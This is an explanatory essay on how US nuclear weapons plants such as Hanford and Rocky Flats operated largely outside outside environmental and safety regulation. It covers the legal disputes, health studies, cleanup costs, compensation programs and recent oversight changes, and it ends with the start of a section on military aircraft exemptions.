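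For years the Department of Energy controlled its contractors mainly through their contracts. It could cut a company's fee or replace the company, but it could not impose fines. Congress authorized fines for violations of nuclear safety rules in 1988 and extended them to ordinary workplace hazards in 2002. The department's current worker-safety rule adopts most of OSHA's standards, so a weapons plant and a private factory now face similar limits on hazards like solvent vapor. But the department still inspects the plants and sets the radiation rules itself.

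### The dispute over hazardous waste

Making weapons parts also produces ordinary chemical waste, from processes such as electroplating and metalworking. Two sections of RCRA, the 1976 hazardous-waste law, supported different answers on whether the law covered this waste. Section 6001 requires every federal facility to obey federal, state and local waste rules, including permit requirements, unless the President exempts it. Section 1006(a) applies RCRA to activities under the Atomic Energy Act only to the extent that doing so is "not inconsistent" with that act's requirements.

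The Energy Department argued that section 1006(a) exempted its weapons plants from RCRA altogether. It compared the two laws as whole systems and found three conflicts. RCRA gave states a role in permitting, while the Atomic Energy Act gave them none over federal plants. RCRA let the EPA and the states set waste standards, a power the department said the Atomic Energy Act gave it. RCRA required access for inspectors and publication of information, while the Atomic Energy Act restricted weapons data. In 1982 the department ordered its plants to follow the EPA's procedures "to the extent practicable," but denied that RCRA bound them.

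The EPA accepted that some waste rules would have to yield to weapons production, and that a state could not be allowed to close a weapons plant. But it wanted the Energy Department to identify each rule that caused a conflict. The disagreement went to the Justice Department, which sided with the EPA in a February 1984 opinion.

The Department of Justice's *Application of the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act* (1984) found several weaknesses in the Energy Department's case. The Energy Department claimed that Congress had written the "not inconsistent" exception only to keep private nuclear plants under RCRA, but the text doesn't distinguish between private and federal activities. The opinion also declined to treat every safety order the department wrote as a "requirement" of the Atomic Energy Act. On that reading, the department could have escaped a waste rule by issuing its own order.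 Congress had also let the President grant a blanket exemption. The department already accepted that the Clean Water Act covered the same plants, and it had settled most conflicts with the EPA under that act by negotiation.

Under the opinion, the department could refuse a particular rule only if the rule would reveal restricted data, prevent the department from carrying out work that Congress had authorized, or clash with operational needs unique to making nuclear materials. These grounds are closer to a capability penalty than to a compliance cost, since expense alone would not satisfy any of them. The opinion also expressed doubt that a state could shut down a weapons plant by denying it a permit.

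Two months later a federal court reached the same conclusion about Y-12, a plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that made weapons components. In May 1983 the department had disclosed that Y-12 released about two million pounds of mercury between 1950 and 1977. The Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation sued that September.

Judge Robert Taylor held that the Atomic Energy Act did not give the Department of Energy exclusive authority over health and safety at Y-12, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Legal Envtl. Assistance Found. v. Hodel* (1984). The department had presented no evidence that obeying the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA) would expose restricted data. The judge would not assume that it would, just as he would not assume that RCRA forces private companies to give up trade secrets. The department could ask the President for an exemption if national security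 required one, and unless it did, the court had no reason to weigh national security. He also found that Y-12 was discharging pollutants at places its water permit didn't cover.

The judge ordered the department to comply with both laws but refused to halt operations or impose fines. In this case, at least, ending the exemption imposed a compliance cost, but Y-12 kept making weapons parts, partly because of the judge's restraint.

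The Energy Department continued to regulate its own radioactive material. RCRA excludes the main nuclear materials from its definition of waste, and the Supreme Court had held in 1976 that the Clean Water Act doesn't cover them either. That left the question of who would regulate "mixed waste," which combines radioactive and chemical waste. Mark Schroeder, an Energy Department lawyer on the 1992 panel, said the department decided only around 1986 that it would regulate the radioactive part and the EPA or the state would regulate the chemicals. He said this division led to debate in every permit decision and cleanup agreement.

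### Outside enforcement arrives, 1988 to 1992

The 1986 Chernobyl accident drew attention to the safety of American reactors that made weapons material. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent agency with five expert members. The board can inspect and investigate, but it can't license, fine or close a plant. Its main tool is a recommendation, which the Energy Secretary must publicly accept or reject. The Energy Department has rejected at least one, on the tritium facilities at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. Because the board can't impose penalties, it depends on seeing problems early. The law entitles it to "prompt and unfettered access" to facilities, people and information.

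Washington State gained more control over Hanford in May 1989, when the Energy Department, the EPA and the state's Department of Ecology signed the Hanford Federal Facility Agreement and Consent Order, better known as the Tri-Party Agreement. The "federal facility agreement" part satisfies the Superfund law, which requires a federal agency to agree with the EPA on the cleanup of its worst sites. The "consent order" part is an enforcement order under hazardous-waste law that the Energy Department agreed to in advance.

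An action plan attached to the agreement divides the work into dated milestones. Hanford could not comply with the waste laws immediately, so the agreement gave the department time to comply and gave the state deadlines it could enforce. The parties have repeatedly renegotiated these deadlines, partly because some of the waste was very hard to treat. The agreement provides little evidence about whether environmental rules would have hampered weapons production, because Hanford had stopped making plutonium by then.

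Three weeks after the signing, on June 6, 1989, FBI and EPA agents raided Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made plutonium parts for weapons. They suspected its contractor, Rockwell International, of illegally storing, treating and dumping waste. In 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty to ten environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million. Sovereign immunity did not protect Rockwell because it was a private company and the federal government was prosecuting it. Prosecutors did not charge any Energy Department officials.

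States still could not be sure of their power to fine the department. In *Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992), a case about the Fernald plant, the Supreme Court ruled against Ohio on narrow points of wording. RCRA and the Clean Water Act let citizens sue the United States as a "person," but the sections on fines use a general definition of "person" that leaves the United States out. The Court also read "sanctions" in the Clean Water Act to mean fines that force an agency to obey a court order, not fines that punish past violations.

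Congress was already debating a bill to allow such fines. Schroeder objected that the money would come out of cleanup, and that the department would set its priorities by which states were most aggressive rather than which sites were most dangerous. The administration also feared that fines would hinder its efforts to restart weapons plants, according to *Sovereign Immunity and the National Nuclear Security Administration* (Schefski, Perkins and Werner, 2001). The department advised President George H. W. Bush to veto the bill, but he signed it as the Federal Facility Compliance Act on October 6, 1992. The act allowed punitive fines against federal agencies under RCRA but left the Court's reading of the Clean Water Act in place. It also gave the department a three-year grace period for storing mixed waste, for which almost no treatment plants existed.

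Schefski and colleagues, who favor outside enforcement, report that the department's "parade of horribles" never happened. Contractors found new treatment methods, states cooperated, and by 1999 a network of mixed-waste facilities was working fairly smoothly. This is good evidence that the department exaggerated the financial danger, but weaker evidence that it exaggerated the danger to production, because the largest plants had already stopped making weapons material by late 1992.

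In 1999, after allegations of Chinese spying at Los Alamos, Congress put the weapons plants under the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency inside the Department of Energy. The law required the agency to comply with environmental "statutes and substantive requirements." State attorneys general feared that courts would read this phrase as excusing the agency from permits and fines, as the Supreme Court had excused federal plants in Kentucky from state air permits. Congress's auditors disagreed, and the chairmen of the armed services committees stated for the record that existing consents to state regulation still applied.

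### Why Rocky Flats stopped making weapon cores

Rocky Flats was the country's main producer of pits, the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons. From 1952 it often made more than 1,000 a year, a rate no American plant has approached since. Freedom from outside rules may well have helped it make so many. Accidents interrupted production, including a plutonium fire in 1969 that shut part of the plant for months, but output recovered each time.

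In late 1989, about six months after the raid, Energy Secretary James Watkins suspended plutonium operations at the plant over nuclear safety. The plant had poor procedures and training, and about 60 pounds of plutonium had collected in its ventilation ducts, where too much in one place could set off a chain reaction. The raid was not the immediate cause, since the plant had kept working with plutonium for months afterwards. The new safety board called for a full review of the plant's readiness before any restart. The department expected to resume plutonium operations but never did.

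Environmental rules might have stopped Rocky Flats soon afterwards anyway. In 1988 Idaho's governor had refused to accept any more of its waste. Colorado used its authority under RCRA to limit how much mixed waste the plant could store, and the waste was building up toward that limit. Schroeder said Colorado was also debating limits on radioactivity in water that were below natural levels and "obviously aimed at" Rocky Flats. If he described them correctly, a state could have closed a weapons plant without making anyone noticeably safer. This danger is one of the better arguments for some kind of federal exemption.

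But Schroeder also told the panel that the weapons complex was in "gross non-compliance," which he traced to eight to ten years of neglecting the environment in favor of production. He was the department's own lawyer and was arguing for less state control, so he had little reason to exaggerate the problem. By his account, the department increased production in the 1980s by putting off work it would later have to do.

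The end of the Cold War made the suspension permanent. In January 1992 President Bush canceled further production of the W88, the only warhead for which the department still wanted new pits, and the department gave up on restarting the plant. Schefski and colleagues argue that safety and environmental problems, rather than the end of the Cold War, closed the weapons plants. Their argument fits the 1989 suspension, when the department still wanted pits, better than the 1992 decision to abandon production.

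The last reactor making weapons material at Hanford shut down in 1987, and those at Savannah River shut down in 1988, all over safety. Aging equipment and postponed safety work can explain these shutdowns, but state environmental enforcement can't, because states had no authority over the reactors' nuclear safety. For 15 years the country had essentially no new supply of tritium, a radioactive gas that increases the power of nuclear weapons and must be replaced as it decays. In 2003 it began making tritium again at Watts Bar, a commercial power reactor in Tennessee that the NRC licenses. Production for weapons is therefore possible under a civilian regulator, at least for this material.

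### A production gap of more than three decades

The United States made no pits for its stockpile between 1989 and 2007. Starting in 2007, Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico made about 30 over several years and then stopped. In October 2024 NNSA accepted the first pit of a new series. Congress requires 80 pits a year by 2030, which NNSA plans to make at Los Alamos and at a new plant at Savannah River.

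By August 2025 the project was years late and billions of dollars over its estimates, and the department's deputy secretary ordered a 120-day study of it, according to Axios' *Energy Department orders "special" investigation of plutonium pit problems* (2025). In October 2026 NNSA set a budget of $23.5 billion for the Savannah River plant's main building alone, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building* (2026).

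The gap has probably done less military harm than its length suggests, because the stockpile shrank after the Cold War and pits last a long time. *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* (Spaulding and Asplund, 2026) cites a recent study by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the Pentagon. The study found that the plutonium in existing weapons is aging slowly and does not call their present performance into question. The country lost the ability to make many new weapons quickly, but it hasn't yet needed to do so.

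Safety rules are only one possible reason for the slow recovery. NNSA has also lost much of its manufacturing experience, and its construction program has technical problems. In a 2026 review, GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that eight of NNSA's 12 major early-stage projects were on hold, were being redesigned, had design problems, or did not yet have cost estimates for these issues.

Neither the FBI raid nor the end of the Cold War alone explains why pit production stopped. Production continued after the raid, and the department spent about two years trying to restart the plant. Statements by officials such as Schroeder also show that they knowingly put production first.

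The history can't show what outside regulation would have done from the start. The weapons plants combined secrecy, a monopoly, wartime urgency and self-regulation, and no similar American complex had only some of these for comparison. Plants under an outside regulator might have made fewer weapons in the 1950s and stayed open longer. They might also have had much the same accidents, since some hazards were poorly understood at the time. Rocky Flats shows only that avoiding rules did not secure production for good, and that the exemption had allowed some of the problems that stopped production to build up.

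### What has loosened since 2025

The department is again trying to produce more weapons faster. In April 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (2026) told a Senate subcommittee that the country for the first time faces two near-peer nuclear adversaries. *At Nuclear Deterrence Summit, Lab Directors Frame Regulatory Reform* (Wilden, 2026) reports that Project Velocity, part of an October 2025 memo, rewrites dozens of safety, construction and oversight rules to speed up work on warheads. The directors of the weapons laboratories have presented such changes as key to modernization.

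Some of the changes affect the department's core safety rules. The secret rewriting of reactor orders that NPR uncovered applied to one program, but the title of a memo by the Energy Secretary refers to eliminating the "as low as reasonably achievable" principle for radiation doses from all the department's directives and regulations. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) wrote to the secretary that it had asked for a copy by January 6, 2026, and had not received one by late April.

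NNSA has also approved permanent exemptions from basic nuclear safety requirements for two projects at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles warheads. Under these requirements, operators must analyze what could go wrong and show how they will prevent it. The exemptions may have a sound technical basis, but when the board asked for the reviews behind them, NNSA replied that the reviews were "intended strictly for internal purposes." In May 2026 the department also added expiry dates to several of its regulations. Unlike an expiry date on a waiver, this makes the protection harder to keep, because somebody now has to justify keeping the rule.

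The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board lost its quorum of three in early 2025. The acting chairman left that October, leaving Patricia Lee as the only member, with a term that ends in October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025). The President must nominate new members and the Senate must confirm them. The Spokesman-Review, citing a GAO study, reported that after a year without a quorum, the board can no longer issue formal recommendations, only informal advice.

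The safety board's access to information has also shrunk. In July 2025 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2025) told Congress that the department had not denied it any information in the previous six months. A year later, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) reported eight explicit denials for the first half of 2026 and called its access problems the most significant in its history. It said NNSA had shut the board's staff out of a regular safety call with NNSA sites and out of planning meetings for nuclear experiments in Nevada. The board also had to abandon a review of electrical testers at Pantex that help keep stray current away from nuclear explosives.

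Some officials at the department say it need not answer certain requests while the board lacks a quorum. In a March 2026 memo, senior officials asserted that the secretary may refuse access to matters outside the board's jurisdiction, and NNSA has withheld other papers as drafts or internal deliberations. The board replies that the law allows a refusal only when a person lacks a security clearance or doesn't need the information for their duties. The department claimed similar powers in 2018, and Congress later made the two agencies sign an agreement on access. That agreement is still in force, but the board says the department isn't following it. Neugeboren (2026) reported in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* that the restrictions were still in place in late November 2026.

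The first commercial designs in the Department of Energy's experimental reactor program have started up. In 2025, President Trump ordered the department to authorize at least three advanced reactors outside the NRC and aimed for each to sustain a chain reaction by July 4, 2026. The Department of Energy (2026) announced that the goal had been met when a reactor called Unity became the third to do so. A second announcement by the Department of Energy (2026) reported a fourth soon after. In July the department also cleared the company Oklo to load fuel into a test reactor near Lockhart, Texas, after a readiness review that World Nuclear News' *Oklo cleared to start up test reactor* (2026) describes as rigorous.

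Results from these reactors can now support a civilian license. In October 2026 the NRC finalized a rule that lets companies reuse analyses and test data from Energy Department and military demonstrations (Patel, 2026, *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data*). This could spare companies from repeating good work, but it also means the NRC will sometimes judge a design partly on evidence that a more permissive regulator accepted first.

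The department can rewrite its own orders and stop inviting the board to meetings, but only Congress can take away the power states have had since 1992 to fine it under RCRA. Campaign groups can also still sue. After they won a case under the National Environmental Policy Act in 2024, NNSA agreed to prepare a nationwide environmental study of pit production. In July 2026, Coghlan (2026) complained in *Plaintiffs Demand Release of Critical Documents and Extension of Public Comment Period* that NNSA was withholding three important documents while the public was commenting on the study.

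## What Hanford and other weapons sites cost in health and money

From late 1944, chemical plants at Hanford dissolved uranium fuel from the site's reactors in acid to extract plutonium. This also freed iodine-131, a radioactive gas that went up the stacks and settled on farmland downwind. Cows ate the contaminated grass, and children drank the milk. The body stores iodine in the thyroid, and the same amount gives a child's thyroid a larger dose because it is smaller. Iodine-131 accounted for more than 90 percent of the radiation dose the public received from Hanford, according to the National Academies' *Hanford Site History*.

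The plants released about 740,000 curies of radioactive iodine, most of it between 1944 and 1951, according to *About Exposure to I-131* by ATSDR, the federal agency that studies toxic exposures. (One curie is 37 billion atomic decays per second.) Hess puts the release from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the worst at an American commercial reactor, at less than thirty curies, a figure that fits only the iodine. The reactor also released roughly 2.5 million curies of other gases, mainly xenon, which do much less harm because the body barely absorbs them.

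Hanford could have avoided most of its iodine releases by storing fuel longer before processing it. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so after 90 days less than a thousandth remains. In 1945 managers did not wait that long because they were in a hurry to make a bomb. Waiting would have reduced military capability then, because the plutonium would have arrived weeks later. But a longer wait delays only the first batches, and once enough fuel is in storage, the plants can produce plutonium at the same rate as before. After the war Hanford cooled its fuel for longer and added filters, and releases fell steeply while production grew.

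Hanford's best-known release was deliberate, part of a secret military experiment in December 1949 called the Green Run. The site processed "green" fuel that had cooled for only about 16 days because the Air Force wanted to practice detecting Soviet plutonium plants by their emissions. A later reanalysis estimated the release at about 11,000 curies of iodine-131, give or take 3,000. Nobody warned nearby residents, and the public learned of the experiment only in 1986, when the Energy Department released thousands of pages of old documents. The Green Run accounts for less than 2 percent of the iodine Hanford released, and routine production accounts for the rest.

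### Waste in the river, the soil and the tanks

Eight of Hanford's reactors pumped water from the Columbia River through their cores and back into the river. Before returning the water, operators held it in basins, usually for thirty minutes to four hours, which let only the shortest-lived radioactive substances decay. By 1963, Hess reports, the reactors were discharging an average of 14,500 curies a day. Algae, plankton and fish concentrated radioactive phosphorus to between 5,000 and 170,000 times its level in the water. People were exposed to radiation by eating the fish, and the cities of Pasco and Kennewick drew their drinking water from the river. The contamination fell quickly as the reactors closed, and by 1973 it was almost undetectable in the water, though some remained in the sediment.

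The plutonium plants discharged most of their liquid waste into the ground. Workers first poured it into low spots, then into deep shafts that turned out to be too close to the groundwater. From the late 1940s they used "cribs," shallow gravel-bottomed pits meant to let the soil trap the radioactive particles. By 1970 Hanford had put about 120 billion gallons of liquid waste into the ground, containing some 280 kilograms of plutonium. Fourteen cribs were still receiving waste in the 1990s.

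The most radioactive liquid went into underground tanks. The 149 older tanks have a single steel shell and a design life of twenty years, but many stayed in use for nearly forty. By the mid-1990s, as many as 66 might have leaked a total of about 750,000 gallons.

The largest known leak began in April 1973 in tank 106-T, while workers were still pumping hot waste into it. Someone recorded the liquid level every week, but apparently nobody reviewed the figures. On May 31 a radiation detector in a test well beside the tank went off its scale. The operator told his supervisor, who asked for daily readings and then left them unread on his desk. Another week passed before anyone confirmed the leak, and by then the tank had lost 115,000 gallons. Reviewing the weekly figures would have cost almost nothing and would not have reduced plutonium output.

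### How scientists estimated the doses

Nobody had measured how much iodine each child absorbed in the 1940s, and Hanford had routinely destroyed some of its old records. In 1988 the Energy Department began the Hanford Environmental Dose Reconstruction Project to estimate the doses. The project's *Iodine-131 releases from the Hanford Site, 1944–1947* describes how scientists estimated hourly releases. They calculated how much iodine each load of fuel contained when it left the reactor and how much had decayed by the time workers dissolved the fuel in acid.

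A weather model then estimated where the iodine fell across 75,000 square miles. Other models estimated how much of it reached grass, vegetables and milk. A final program combined these results with a person's addresses and diet to estimate the dose to the thyroid. Because many inputs were uncertain, the program calculated 100 possible doses for each person, varying the inputs each time. A wide spread among the 100 meant the person's dose was poorly known.

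The estimates changed as the work went on. In 1991 the anti-nuclear group WISE International passed on a newspaper report of 450,000 curies for the first years of operation. The later estimate for 1944 to 1947 was 685,000 curies. In the National Academies' *Objectives and Goals of HEDR*, outside reviewers praised the later estimate because it used daily operating records that they considered comprehensive. They had more doubts about the later steps. In the National Academies' *Summary and Conclusions*, they wrote that very few environmental measurements existed for 1944 to 1949 to check the models against, and that the project had accepted some assumptions that tended to raise the dose estimates.

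### The Hanford Thyroid Disease Study

In 1988 Congress ordered a study of whether the iodine had made people ill. Davis, Kopecky and colleagues (*Hanford Thyroid Disease Study Final Report*, 2002) chose 5,199 people from birth records. All were born between 1940 and 1946 to mothers living in seven counties of eastern Washington, some heavily exposed and some hardly at all. About fifty years later, the researchers traced nearly 94 percent of them. Two doctors separately examined each participant, who also had an ultrasound scan and blood tests. Mothers and other relatives answered questions about where the family had bought its milk.

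This gave the researchers usable results for 3,440 people, and they could calculate Hanford doses for 3,191 of them. The doses averaged about 0.17 gray (a measure of the radiation energy that tissue absorbs). If the iodine had caused disease, disease should have been more common among people with higher doses. The researchers tested 14 outcomes, including thyroid cancer, benign nodules and an underactive thyroid, and found no statistically significant increase with dose in any. The result was the same when they estimated the doses in other ways or simply compared people by place of residence.

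CDC, the federal health agency that paid for the study, says in its *HTDS Guide* that the findings suggest any increase in disease was too small for the best available methods to detect, but do not prove that the iodine harmed nobody.

Hanford could have caused several thyroid cancers without the study detecting the effect. Only 14 people with calculated doses had a confirmed thyroid cancer. Davis and colleagues' best estimate was that each gray of radiation raised a person's chance of thyroid cancer by 0.2 percentage points, or about one extra case in the whole group at the average dose. The upper end of their range was 1.7 points per gray, or about nine extra cases, so the study is compatible with Hanford having caused almost none of the 14 cancers or more than half of them.

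The study was more informative about a larger category that also included some benign tumors. The researchers designed it to detect an increase of 5 percentage points per gray. They found an increase of about 0.1 percentage points per gray, with an upper limit of 2.2, which rules out an increase of 5.

Critics focused on the dose estimates. Only 62 percent of the people examined had a relative who could be interviewed about their childhood diet, so the researchers relied partly on standard assumptions for the rest. Random errors in dose estimates usually make a real effect look smaller. The National Research Council reviewed a draft in 2000 and concluded, partly for this reason, that the researchers had been too confident in their negative result. In 2007 Owen Hoffman, a dose specialist who had sat on the study's advisory committee, and several colleagues argued that the results were inconclusive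 and did not contradict studies that had found harm elsewhere.

Fallout from nuclear tests in Nevada further complicated the comparison. Many participants had an estimated thyroid dose from Nevada at least as large as their dose from Hanford, so the people with low Hanford doses were not an unexposed group. The researchers adjusted for this using only rough estimates. They also examined whether they could study the region's nine Native American tribes, whose diets and seasonal travel the dose models did not cover. They advised against it because they calculated that even a study with 6,426 participants would have only a 50% chance of detecting the effect they were looking for. The health effects on the tribes, whose exposures were unusual, therefore remain unknown.

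### What studies of nuclear workers add

Workers are easier to study because many wore badges that recorded their radiation doses. The International Nuclear Workers Study (INWORKS) combines records from France, Britain and the United States, including Hanford and three other American weapons or research sites. *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers* (Richardson, Leuraud and colleagues, 2023) reports on 309,932 workers followed for an average of nearly 35 years. Of these, 28,089 died of solid cancers, which are all cancers except those of the blood and lymph systems.

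The death rate from solid cancer rose by 52 percent per gray, with a range of 27 to 77 percent. Few workers received close to a gray. At the average dose of about 0.018 gray, the same relationship implies an increase of roughly 1 percent, which would account for a few hundred of the solid-cancer deaths. Leukemia is much rarer but more sensitive to radiation. Daniels, Bertke and colleagues (2024), in *Updated findings on temporal variation in radiation-effects on cancer mortality*, report an increase of 268 percent per gray for its main types.

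Radiation limits rest mainly on studies of survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan, who received their doses almost instantly. Richardson and colleagues found no sign that the same dose does less harm when it is spread over years, as experts have often assumed it does. When they looked only at cumulative doses below 0.1 gray, the estimated increase was larger, at 112 percent per gray. It was still positive below 0.05 gray, but below 0.02 gray the data were too sparse to tell whether there was any effect.

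The main puzzle in INWORKS is the weaker link between radiation and cancer among workers hired before 1958, when the weapons plants had the least outside oversight. Their average dose was about twice that of later workers, but their cancer rate rose by only 20 percent per gray, and the uncertainty range included zero. For workers hired later, the increase was 122 percent per gray. The radiation scientist Richard Wakeford has called such differences "disappointingly difficult" to interpret. Richardson, Laurier and colleagues reply in *Worker studies and their interpretation* (2025) that inaccurate early badges are an unlikely explanation, because the leukemia results barely differ between the two groups. They suspect that smoking, which was more common in the older generations, obscures the effect of radiation, but they have no individual smoking records to confirm it.

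The commentary *Low-dose ionizing radiation and the exposure–lag response* (2025) points out that even in this large study, the upper estimate for solid cancer is about three times the lower one. A single plant would have had little chance of detecting a 1 percent increase among its workers. An agency that regulates itself could therefore cause such harm for decades and truthfully report that it had seen no evidence.

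INWORKS also leaves out much of what workers at weapons plants were exposed to. It mainly measures radiation from outside the body, so it provides little information about inhaled plutonium, beryllium dust or solvents.

### The cost of cleaning up

In 2025 the Energy Department estimated that finishing the Hanford cleanup would cost between $364 billion and $589 billion. In its financial accounts, which use different methods, it puts its cleanup liability for all its sites at more than $500 billion. The Washington State Department of Ecology's *Cleanup Catchup* (2025) used the Hanford estimate to calculate that the site needs $6.15 billion in 2026 and $6.76 billion in 2027 to meet its legal deadlines, and that work will continue until 2086. Congress has recently provided about $3 billion a year. A shortfall like this tends to raise the total cost, because the department must pay for guards,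 monitoring and maintenance every year until the work is done.

The largest task is treating the roughly 56 million gallons of waste in the tanks. The department plans to vitrify much of it, or turn it into glass, so that water cannot easily carry it away. Construction of the plant began in 2002, and treatment began in October 2025. The plant treated 250,000 gallons in its first year, according to The Daily Chronicle's *1 year later, Eastern Washington state plant ramps up radioactive waste treatment*. At that rate, emptying the tanks would take more than two centuries, although a first year is a poor guide to a plant's eventual speed. So far the plant treats only the less radioactive part of the waste, and the facility for the most dangerous part is still under construction.

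The department now wants to mix some of the waste with a cement-like grout instead, which is cheaper and faster. It calls this combination of glass and grout the "dual path." The public could comment on the necessary permit changes until October 9, 2026, according to Hanford Site's *Event Calendar*. Crews are also moving waste out of the old single-shell tanks. Seattle DJC's *Hanford completes 24th tank waste retrieval* reported in August 2026 that they had finished the 24th of 149, which leaves about 125.

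These sums do not measure what the exemption cost, because plutonium production would have created expensive waste under any regulator. They also partly reflect how clean the public now wants the site to be and how poorly the cleanup has been managed.

### Why claimants went to Congress

People who believed the weapons program had made them ill usually lost in court. The leading case, *Allen v. United States*, concerned fallout from the Nevada tests. Nearly 1,200 people sued. The judge tried 24 of their claims as test cases and in 1984 ruled in favor of ten. He found that the government had negligently failed to warn people downwind, to measure their exposure properly and to teach them simple precautions.

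The appeals court reversed that decision in 1987 without deciding whether the government had been negligent. A 1946 law lets people sue the United States for negligence, but not over "discretionary" acts, meaning decisions that involve a policy judgment. The court held that the Atomic Energy Commission's choices about how much to warn and monitor were discretionary, even if negligent. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Navajo uranium miners had lost on the same ground in 1985.

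Hanford's neighbors also sued the companies that had run the site. The courts rejected the companies' argument that they were only following government orders. But each claimant had to prove that Hanford had probably caused his or her illness, and in a 2005 trial of six test cases, only two won. The last settlements came in 2015, about 25 years after the first suits. The government had promised to cover the companies' liability, so taxpayers paid for both the defense and the awards.

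Congress created two programs that avoid most of these difficulties. One, under the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990, covers uranium workers and people exposed to fallout. They need to show only that they lived or worked in a listed place during the covered period and developed a listed disease. By the time the program lapsed in June 2024, it had awarded more than $2.6 billion to over 40,000 claimants.

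Congress revived and expanded the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act in July 2025. People exposed to fallout now receive $100,000 instead of $50,000, and the covered area includes all of New Mexico, where the first atomic test took place in 1945. Uranium workers can qualify for work done through 1990, rather than 1971. The law also added people who lived near weapons waste in parts of Missouri, Tennessee, Kentucky and Alaska, but not people downwind of Hanford. Claims are due by the end of 2027.

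The second program, which Congress created in 2000, covers workers at nuclear weapons sites. It pays $150,000 for certain cancers and lung diseases, and up to $250,000 more for disability and lost wages from toxic exposures. Including medical bills, it has paid more than $25 billion. A worker with cancer normally qualifies if radiation was at least as likely as not to have caused it, and the program uses the high end of the estimated range for that probability. At some sites, including Hanford for much of its history, the records were too poor to estimate doses. Workers from those periods can qualify without a dose estimate if they have a listed cancer.

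Both programs deliberately give claimants the benefit of the doubt, so the number of payments doesn't show how many people the weapons program harmed. If the INWORKS estimates are right, radiation caused only a small share of the cancers among typical workers. But someone who died before 2000, or whose illness is not on a list, may have received nothing.

### How much of the harm came from the exemption

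The thyroid study and INWORKS estimate the harm radiation did. To estimate how much of that harm the exemption caused, we would need to know what a similar plant would have done under outside rules.

The exemption probably contributed little to the harm from Hanford's iodine. The site released about 93 percent of it by the end of 1947, when no federal rule limited radioactive air pollution from any plant, so Hanford needed no exemption. Scientists already knew that iodine collects in the thyroid, but they recognized only later that people were exposed mainly through milk. Wartime urgency explains why 1945 was the worst year. Secrecy caused separate harm because families who didn't know about the releases could not protect themselves. When a fire at Britain's Windscale plutonium plant released about 20,000 curies of iodine-131 in 1957, by contrast, the authorities banned the sale of local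 milk within days.

The liquid waste is a stronger case against the exemption. Civilian reactors needed licenses from the 1950s, and hazardous-waste rules bound private industry from 1980, yet Hanford was still discharging waste into the soil in the 1990s. The law left the Energy Department to police itself, so no outside inspector could require it to replace its aging tanks or even to read the gauges. However, ordinary power plants are a poor comparison because they do not dissolve their fuel and so never produce this kind of waste.

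A better comparison is West Valley, in western New York, the only commercial plant in the United States to extract plutonium and uranium from used reactor fuel. It operated under a civilian license from 1966 to 1972 and stored about 600,000 gallons of highly radioactive waste in a tank that did not leak into the ground. But other leaks contaminated the site's groundwater, and the cleanup had cost about $3.1 billion by 2021 and was far from finished. West Valley processed about 640 metric tons of fuel, so that is nearly $5 million a ton. Hanford processed roughly 97,000 tons, and the department's estimate for its remaining cleanup is about $4 million to $6 million a ton. The comparison is crude, since the plants differed in size and some of West Valley's fuel was more radioactive. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran Hanford, also licensed West Valley, so West Valley's regulator wasn't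 fully independent. Still, the comparison doesn't support the idea that a civilian license alone would have made Hanford cheap to clean up.

American self-regulation didn't produce unusually high doses on workers' radiation badges. In INWORKS, the average American worker, most often from a self-regulated weapons or research site, received 0.017 gray. The French average, from a mix of civilian and military employers, was 0.013, and the British average was 0.020. This may be because a weapons plant needs healthy workers and because the badges let managers see overexposure. Managers had no comparable warning of groundwater contamination.

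The Soviet Union's first plutonium plant, Mayak in the southern Urals, did far more harm than Hanford. Between 1949 and 1956 it dumped nearly three million curies of liquid waste into the Techa, a small river from which villagers drank. In 1957 a waste tank exploded and spread another two million curies across the countryside. Hanford's reactors released more curies than that into the Columbia in a typical year of the early 1960s, but most of the radioactivity decayed quickly and the river is very large, whereas the Techa received long-lived strontium and cesium. Many of Mayak's early workers also received very high doses. *Radiation studies in the Southern Urals* (2025) describes the continuing research on these workers and the people of the Techa.

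Mayak caused harm on this scale without American exemption clauses or sovereign immunity doctrine, so neither is necessary for such harm. Hanford and Mayak both worked in secret under intense pressure to produce plutonium, and neither had an outside regulator who could stop it. States and citizens could later sue to enforce the waste laws at the American plants, while Soviet plants faced no equivalent pressure in those years. The Soviet government did not publicly acknowledge the 1957 explosion until 1989.

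## Military aircraft outside civil aviation rules

Military aircraft share airspace with airliners, so they cannot operate with as little contact with a civilian regulator as the nuclear weapons plants had for decades. American law exempts them from the civil rules on design, maintenance and crews but holds them to most of the rules on flying.

### What public aircraft status covers

Federal law divides aircraft into civil and public, and an aircraft that the armed forces fly for military purposes is a public aircraft. The builder of a civil airliner must prove to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that the design meets the agency's safety standards, and each airplane then needs its own airworthiness certificate. Mechanics must follow FAA maintenance rules, and pilots need FAA licenses. These requirements apply only to civil aircraft, so military aircraft fall outside their scope.

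The rules on right of way, minimum altitudes and air traffic clearances apply to both military and civil aircraft. Congress put one civilian agency in charge of the airspace in 1958, after two collisions that spring. An Air Force fighter hit a United Airlines plane near Las Vegas, killing 49 people, and a month later a military trainer hit an airliner over Maryland, killing 12. The armed forces may still depart from air traffic rules in a "military emergency or urgent military necessity," but they must give the FAA notice as early as they can.

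Each military service has its own airworthiness authority instead of using civil certificates. The authority's engineers check a design against a common Defense Department handbook of criteria for structures, engines, software and other systems. If an aircraft falls short, a senior official can accept the risk in writing and let it fly. The services also qualify their own pilots and investigate their own accidents.

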